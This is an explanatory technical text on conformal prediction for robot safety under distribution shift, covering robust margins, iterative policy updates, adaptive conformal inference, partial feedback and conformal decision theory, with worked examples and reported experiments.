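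Labelled deployment scenarios can help set the radius, but unlabelled photographs don't show the correct actions, which the scores depend on. If 200 labelled scenarios contain no sealed jar, the developer can be 95% confident that jars make up less than about 1.5% of deployment scenarios. However, a team with those 200 scenarios could calibrate on them directly and would then need no radius. A robust method is more useful when the team can measure the shift under some conditions and has good reason to think it will be no larger under others.

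### Calibration data for an observed condition

In 2024, Yiqi Zhao and colleagues applied robust conformal prediction to runtime verification, which means checking while a system runs whether it will satisfy a formal specification. Their method bounds the shift using an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. The developer must choose the measure and the radius in advance. *When Environments Shift* notes that with a single fixed calibration distribution, as in this method, the margin can grow large enough to make the controller too cautious.

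The paper instead proposes moving the calibration distribution closer to deployment and adding a margin only for the remaining difference. The robot measures a quantity that describes current conditions, such as traffic density, and a diffusion model generates calibration data to match. In the efficient version, the model directly generates the errors of the robot's motion predictions, without simulating whole scenes. The controller keeps the robot clear of a region around each predicted position, and the robust threshold determines how large these regions are.

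The researchers tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles. They measured the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. Across ten test environments, the obstacles' destinations moved progressively further sideways. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five environments and kept the other five as unseen conditions, four of which lay between training conditions. The target was 90%.

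| Calibration data | Margin | Result when the vehicle planned its route only once |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed condition | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated for the measured speed | None | Some safety violations |
| Generated for the measured speed | Estimated from test data | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |
| Generated for the measured speed | Computed from the diffusion model's error | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |

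Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. A vehicle that keeps observing the obstacles can correct some of its mistakes, so a low collision rate doesn't by itself show that the prediction regions are valid.

The experiment supports combining generated data with a margin, because generated data alone were not enough. But the developers had to specify sideways speed as the variable that changed, and nearly all the unseen conditions were intermediate speeds. If an obstacle moved sideways at a familiar speed and then stopped suddenly, the diffusion model would generate the same scores as for an ordinary obstacle.

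When no test data exist for the measured value of a new condition, the method pools data from the most similar conditions and estimates the radius from those. The resulting margin also assumes that the errors change smoothly between conditions.

### Shifts caused by the robot's own policy

A robot can also cause a shift by changing its own behaviour. If a car starts to drive faster, pedestrians may cross the road differently, so that calibration data collected around the slower car no longer match their behaviour. Recalibrating on new data then gives a different safety distance, which changes how the car drives and may change the pedestrians' behaviour again.

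Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by limiting how much each change of policy can matter. The robot works in rounds:

1. Start with a safety radius around each predicted position that is large enough to be safe.
2. Run the resulting policy many times and record how far other people or robots move from their predicted paths.
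3. Use conformal prediction to find the radius q that would have been sufficient under this policy.
4. Add a margin for the change to the next policy. The margin is a sensitivity constant β times the largest change in the robot's controls.
5. Compute the new policy with the new radius, and repeat.

The fourth step needs the next policy, which in turn depends on the radius. The researchers solve this by also assuming a limit on how strongly the policy responds to the radius. Multiplying this limit by β gives a single constant κ. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the current radius, the next radius is

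(q + κ × current radius) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with one controlled quadcopter and five others, the starting radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first calibration gave a q of about 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. The first calibration did not justify dropping straight to 1.31 metres, because that figure was valid only for the flight path planned with the 8-metre radius. After five rounds the radius was close to 1 metre.

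A simulation with a car and a pedestrian shows why the margin matters. The target was for 90% of pedestrian paths to stay within the predicted region, and the method with the margin met it in every round while the radius shrank. When the researchers recalibrated each round without a margin, the share fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the policy stopped changing much. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence, since all the methods avoided every collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover the quadcopter test because it requires κ to be below one third, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on that condition.

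The kind of change specified in advance is how others respond to the robot's controls. The developer must know a safe starting radius and a value of β that holds for everyone the robot will meet. A pedestrian who ignores the car until it reaches a certain speed and then jumps back violates this assumption, because a tiny change in speed causes a large change in movement. The guarantee also assumes that the pedestrians' own intentions follow the same distribution in every round. The margin doesn't account for shifts unrelated to the car's policy, such as children chasing balls into the road after a school opens nearby.

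*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots, where a change in one robot's safety margin can affect the errors of all the others. The method calibrates on whole missions instead of individual robots, because robots on the same mission influence each other. The user can allow some robots to fail, for example by requiring that at least four out of five keep track of a moving target. The developer must specify a limit on how much the score for each class of robot can rise when any safety margin changes. This limit must hold for the same mission under the old and new margins, with the same starting positions, obstacles and sensor noise. New missions must still come from the same distribution as the calibration missions, so an obstacle of a kind that never occurs in that distribution remains an unsupported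 hazard.

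## Adjusting the threshold during deployment

A robust margin works only if the developer correctly bounds the size of the shift before deployment. A robot that learns the outcomes of its tasks can instead adjust its threshold as it goes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a rule for doing this. The rule's guarantee holds for every sequence of scenarios, including those with unsupported hazards, but it bounds only the long-run share of misses and doesn't apply to any single task.

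### The update rule and its proof

The user chooses an error level ε as before. The planner also keeps a working error level, εₜ, which changes after every task t.

1. Compute the threshold from the calibration scores as usual, with εₜ in place of ε.
2. Build the prediction set and carry out the task, with or without help.
3. Find out whether the set contained the correct action. The error is 0 if it did and 1 if it did not.
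4. Update the working level:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − error),

where the step size γ is a small positive number.

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A covered task raises it by 0.0005, which makes later sets slightly smaller. If the working level falls below 0, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every action. If it rises above 1, the set is empty.

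When the working level is below 0, the planner can't miss, so the next update raises the level. When it is above 1, the planner is certain to miss, so the next update lowers it. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

The rest of the proof is addition. Over T tasks with M misses, the updates add up to

final level = starting level + γ(εT − M).

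Rearranging gives

M/T − ε = (starting level − final level) / (γT).

The final level is at least −γ, so the error rate exceeds ε by at most (ε₁ + γ)/(γT), where ε₁ is the starting level. The final level is also at most 1 + γ, so the error rate falls short of ε by at most (1 − ε₁ + γ)/(γT). Both limits shrink towards zero as the robot completes more tasks.

The proof uses only the facts that a set with every action never misses and an empty set always does. It doesn't depend on exchangeability, P and Q, or a good model. Because the proof assumes so little, a planner can again meet its target while ignoring the scene, for example by offering every action on nine tasks and none on the tenth.

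For 1,000 tasks with ε = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the larger of the two limits is 0.905/5, or 0.181. After 100 days at ten tasks a day, the average error may differ from the target by up to about 18 percentage points. The limit falls to one percentage point after 18,100 tasks, or about five years at that rate.

However, the 18-point limit applies only on the cautious side, where the robot makes fewer mistakes than the target. The limit on excess errors is 0.105/5, or 0.021, so the robot makes at most 121 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. A starting level of 0.9 would swap the two limits and allow 281 mistakes. Gibbs and Candès argue that the general bound is close to the best possible without assumptions about how good the starting level is.

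They tested the rule on the daily volatility of stock prices, where the true value is known the next day. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the 90% target.

### What the long-run average permits

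As with the marginal guarantee, the permitted errors can all fall on one hazard. If the robot encounters a sealed jar once in 1,000 tasks and mishandles it every time, these failures add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, and the threshold updates offset them by reducing errors on other tasks.

A single miss has little effect on later sets. With 400 fixed calibration scores, it moves the threshold from the 361st smallest score to the 363rd. The new threshold applies to every scene, whether it contains a jar or a sponge, and nine covered tasks undo the change. At ten tasks a day, the planner is back at its old threshold within a day, and its handling of jars is unchanged.

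The rule reacts more strongly if the robot moves to a home where every task involves a sealed jar. But if the correct action's score is always above all 400 calibration scores, only an infinite threshold covers it. Starting from a working level of 0.1, the robot has to fail 22 times in a row before the threshold becomes infinite. It then asks about the jar for a few tasks, its working level rises until the threshold is finite again, and it fails. From then on it repeatedly asks nine times and fails once, so its error rate approaches the promised 10%.

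To break this cycle, the team has to keep the information that the update discards. It can add the new jar scenarios to the calibration set, retrain the model on the corrections, or give sealed jars a separate threshold, which needs nine examples at this error level. These steps help only after the team has recognised the problem.

The planner sets its threshold from earlier outcomes, so however fast it updates, it can't adjust for jars until one has burst. A correction afterwards may be good enough for a misplaced sponge, but when the harm is irreversible, a lower error rate on later tasks doesn't make up for it.

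The update can also make the robot less careful just before it encounters a hazard. After 200 covered tasks in a row, the working level has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, and the threshold has fallen from the 361st to the 321st smallest score. A developer who cares only about excess errors can prevent this by capping the working level at ε. The limit of 121 mistakes in 1,000 tasks still holds, because the cap can only lower the working level. With the cap, the robot will ask more often than a 10% error rate requires.

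### When the robot never learns that it erred

The third step of the procedure requires feedback after every task. KnowNo gets feedback only when it asks for help, because the person's answer shows whether the set contained the correct action. It gets none when it acts alone, as it did in a third of its kitchen trials.

If the developer counts missing feedback as success, every unnoticed mistake raises the working level. The prediction sets then shrink, so the robot acts alone more often and receives even less feedback. The proof still limits the recorded error rate, but the true rate can be much higher. If the planner instead skips the update when there is no feedback, the limit covers only the tasks with feedback, which are the ones where the robot was unsure enough to ask for help.

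Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a version for feedback that arrives only some of the time. It adjusts the threshold q directly instead of the working level. If the chance of feedback on a task is p, the update is

new q = q + (γ/p)(error − ε) if feedback arrives, and no change otherwise.

Dividing each update by p, the probability of observing the outcome, makes up for the missing updates. With p = 0.2, each observed outcome counts five times, so on average the threshold moves as it would with full feedback. This works only if p is above zero for every task. A robot that never gets feedback when it acts alone doesn't meet this condition, but a developer could fix that by having a person review a random fifth of those tasks.

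Zhao and colleagues state their error limit for every run, but it can hold only on average over the random arrival of feedback. If no feedback arrives, the threshold never changes, and the robot could be wrong every time. With p = 0.2, there is an 11% chance of no feedback in ten tasks. The limit also requires that, given the scene and the history, the arrival of feedback does not depend on whether the robot erred. A person who speaks up only after noticing a mistake violates this condition, as does one who overlooks every mistake involving a lid.

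Their robot system, ConformalDAgger, uses this update to decide when to ask an expert for a demonstration, and later retrains the robot on what the expert did. In a simulation, a robot carried a cup to the expert's preferred location. The expert offered unprompted corrections about 20% of the time and always answered when asked. When the expert switched to another location, feedback rose to about 60% of the time with ConformalDAgger, compared with about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several copies of the robot's policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. That 20% is still twice the error level Zhao and colleagues set in their other experiments.

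They also had a robot arm wipe a line off a whiteboard while its human teacher changed from straight strokes to a zigzag. The arm asked for more help after the change and learned a clearer zigzag than it did with two of the three competing methods. When the simulated robot's starting position changed instead, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real deployments are finite.

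A team can also collect feedback in batches. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study language models that choose from a list of options, as KnowNo's does. Their system certifies a separate threshold for each kind of data that has labelled examples. It uses a more cautious threshold for unfamiliar inputs, for which Saeed and colleagues say no such guarantee is possible. They set a 10% limit on errors among the questions the model answers. In 27 tests on shifted data, the error rate exceeded this limit 3 to 5 times with their learned uncertainty score, compared with 9 to 14 times with conformal prediction sets. Adapting the model to a new kind of data also requires a labelled batch.

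### Moving obstacles

In motion planning, a robot usually gets feedback without human help, because after predicting a pedestrian's path it soon sees where the pedestrian went. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this feedback to adjust the size of the regions that a robot must avoid.

The robot can check a prediction for six steps ahead only after six steps, so feedback on longer predictions comes late. At each moment, the planner therefore scores the predictions that have just come due, and it keeps a separate working level for each number of steps ahead. The proof covers only predictions one step ahead. It shows that if the planner can always find a route around the regions, the average probability of safety is at least 1 − ε, minus a term that shrinks over time.

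This last condition often failed in Dixit and colleagues' tests, in which a simulated drone had to dodge a frisbee. They ran 1,000 simulations at each error level and compared their method with a bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling past data, and a Kalman filter, which assumes normally distributed errors.

| Error level | Method | Simulations with a feasible route | Frisbee avoided in those simulations |
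|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% |
| 5% | Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% |
| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% |

The adaptive method let the drone pass much closer to the frisbee, which avoids needless detours. But in 16% to 19% of simulations the planner ran out of feasible routes, and the last column excludes those cases. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in region size when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

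In KnowNo, a set containing every action is safe because the robot can always ask a person. A drone in flight cannot rely on asking a person, and an infinite region around an obstacle would leave it nowhere to go. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the region at the furthest the obstacle could physically be from its predicted position, which requires knowing how fast the obstacle can accelerate. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar adaptive regions for robots that can observe only part of their surroundings, and blocks actions that would enter the regions.

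### Adjusting decisions directly

A prediction region can grow because of a pedestrian who is nowhere near the robot's path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting how cautiously the robot acts instead of how large its regions are. A control variable λ ranks the available decisions, with lower values for more cautious ones. After each decision, the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1 and applies the familiar update:

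new λ = λ + η(ε − loss),

where η is the step size.

The bound requires a safe fallback. There must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

where λ₁ is the starting value. If λ starts one unit above the safe value, η = 0.1 and K = 5, the excess after 1,000 steps is at most 15/1,000, or 0.015.

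Lekeufack and colleagues note that a prediction set always has such a fallback, because it can contain everything, but a physical decision may not. Someone who knows the task has to establish that a fallback exists. A robot can put down an unheated jar, but once it has overheated the jar, it may have no safe action left. Even with a fallback, a jar can burst in one step, while the theorem allows K steps for the losses to come down.

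They tested the method on a video of pedestrians at a busy crossing, with the robot's movements simulated. The target was an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to cross | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.2 m | Yes |
| Adaptive regions, steps of 0.01 and 0.1 | 25–27 s | 4.6–4.8 m | 0.8 m | Yes |
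| Conformal decisions, step of 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.6 m | Yes |
| Conformal decisions, steps of 100 to 1,000 | 16–17 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never crossed | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No |

With a large enough step, adjusting decisions was faster and safer than adjusting regions. The adaptive regions sometimes grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that the robot had to stop, and pedestrians walked into it because they were recordings and couldn't step aside.

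These averages are a poor guide to safety. Every planner's average exceeded the two-metre target, but the planner that ignored people and the one with a step size of 50 both collided with someone. Avoiding collisions depended on choosing the right step size, which the theorem doesn't determine.

The same method suits another of their tests much better. A simulated robot picked items off a conveyor belt and adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps below 5%. Over 1,000 simulations, it kept the average failure rate within the limit while maintaining a high output. An average is a reasonable measure of safety here because a failed grasp is immediately visible, does little harm, and gives the robot the feedback it needs for the next item.

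Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, combine conformal decision theory with control barrier functions, which are constraints that keep a system inside a safe region. Their robot tightens or loosens the constraints based on its recent prediction errors, which it learns at the end of each prediction period. To ensure that a sufficiently cautious controller exists, they assume that prediction errors are bounded, which is true, for example, when everyone moves at a limited speed in a closed space. Their theorem limits only the average gap between the predicted constraint and the true one, so it too allows a large gap at a particular moment.

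### Faster adaptation

The best step size depends on how quickly the data change, which the developer rarely knows. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several versions of the rule in parallel with different step sizes, and favour those that have recently done well. They prove limits on performance over shorter periods. These limits depend on how much the ideal working level changes within each period.

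They also respond to Osbert Bastani and colleagues, who had pointed out that the original rule can reach its average just by alternating between sets that are too large and too small. The robot that asks about nine jars and mishandles the tenth is an extreme case of this. The newer method did not show this pattern in tests on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts, but its proof doesn't rule out mistakes on rare hazards.

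*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) presents another way to speed up adaptation. Whenever a new outcome arrives, the method refits the model and recomputes its errors on past examples, so that the calibration scores reflect the updated model. Jun and Ohn measure adaptation by recovery time, the number of steps before coverage returns to its target after a shift. Their prediction intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of competing methods. The method requires a model that can be refit with a simple formula, which excludes large language models. Its guarantee is again a long-run average, and recovery begins only after a mistake, even when it is fast.

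### The cost of tight control on stable data

The update rule keeps moving the threshold even when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when this kind of control makes a planner less accurate on stable data. They consider methods that keep the observed error rate close to its target after every number of tasks T and for every possible sequence of data:

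|M/T − ε| ≤ κT^(−β),

where M is again the number of misses and κ is a constant. A larger β requires tighter control. They then suppose that the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution, and compare the method with an ideal planner that knows the distribution and has exactly the right coverage on every task. The cost is the number of tasks on which one planner's set contains the correct answer and the other's doesn't.

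The behavior changes at β = 1/2 because of chance variation. Even the ideal planner doesn't make exactly εT mistakes. With independent draws, its number of mistakes has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)T), which is 30 for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 tasks. The standard deviation of its error rate therefore shrinks like T^(−1/2). A requirement looser than this rarely interferes with the ideal planner, but a tighter one rules out its normal variation and forces the method to depart from the ideal planner.

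| β | Permitted deviation after 10,000 tasks (κ = 1/2) | Lowest possible cost grows like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 315 mistakes | √T |
| 0.5 | 50 mistakes | √T |
| 0.7 | 8 mistakes | T^0.7 |
| 1 | Half a mistake | T |

No method can avoid the √T in the last column, which comes from learning the right threshold from data. The faster growth comes from enforcement, which keeps the tally of excess mistakes within a band. The tally rises and falls at random, so if the band is about w mistakes wide, the tally is at the edge on roughly one task in w. Each time, the method may have to override the normal set. This gives about T/w overrides over T tasks, which is roughly proportional to T^β when w is proportional to T^(1−β).

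Gui and colleagues also give a method whose cost grows at the lowest possible rate. It uses ordinary conformal prediction except at the edge of the band. If another miss would break the upper limit, it includes every action. If another covered task would break the lower limit, it returns an empty set, forcing a miss. With steps that shrink in proportion to t^(−(1−β)), the original update rule's cost grows like T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than necessary for every β between 0 and 1. In their simulations of 250,000 steps, costs grew at rates consistent with the theory.

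A developer can leave out the lower limit, since forcing a robot to fail because it has done too well makes no sense for safety. Gui and colleagues show that when the two limits have different exponents, the smaller exponent determines the cost. Without a meaningful lower limit, the cost again grows only like √T, however tight the upper limit is.

These results describe growth over very long periods, so they matter less for one household robot. For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step of 0.005, the version of the update rule that adjusts the threshold directly allows a deviation of up to 201 mistakes. The ideal planner's standard deviation would reach 201 only after about 450,000 tasks, or 123 years at ten a day. The constant movement of the threshold affects coverage much sooner. If the scores are evenly distributed, it makes coverage vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage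 points, roughly the same as the variation between random sets of 400 calibration scenarios.
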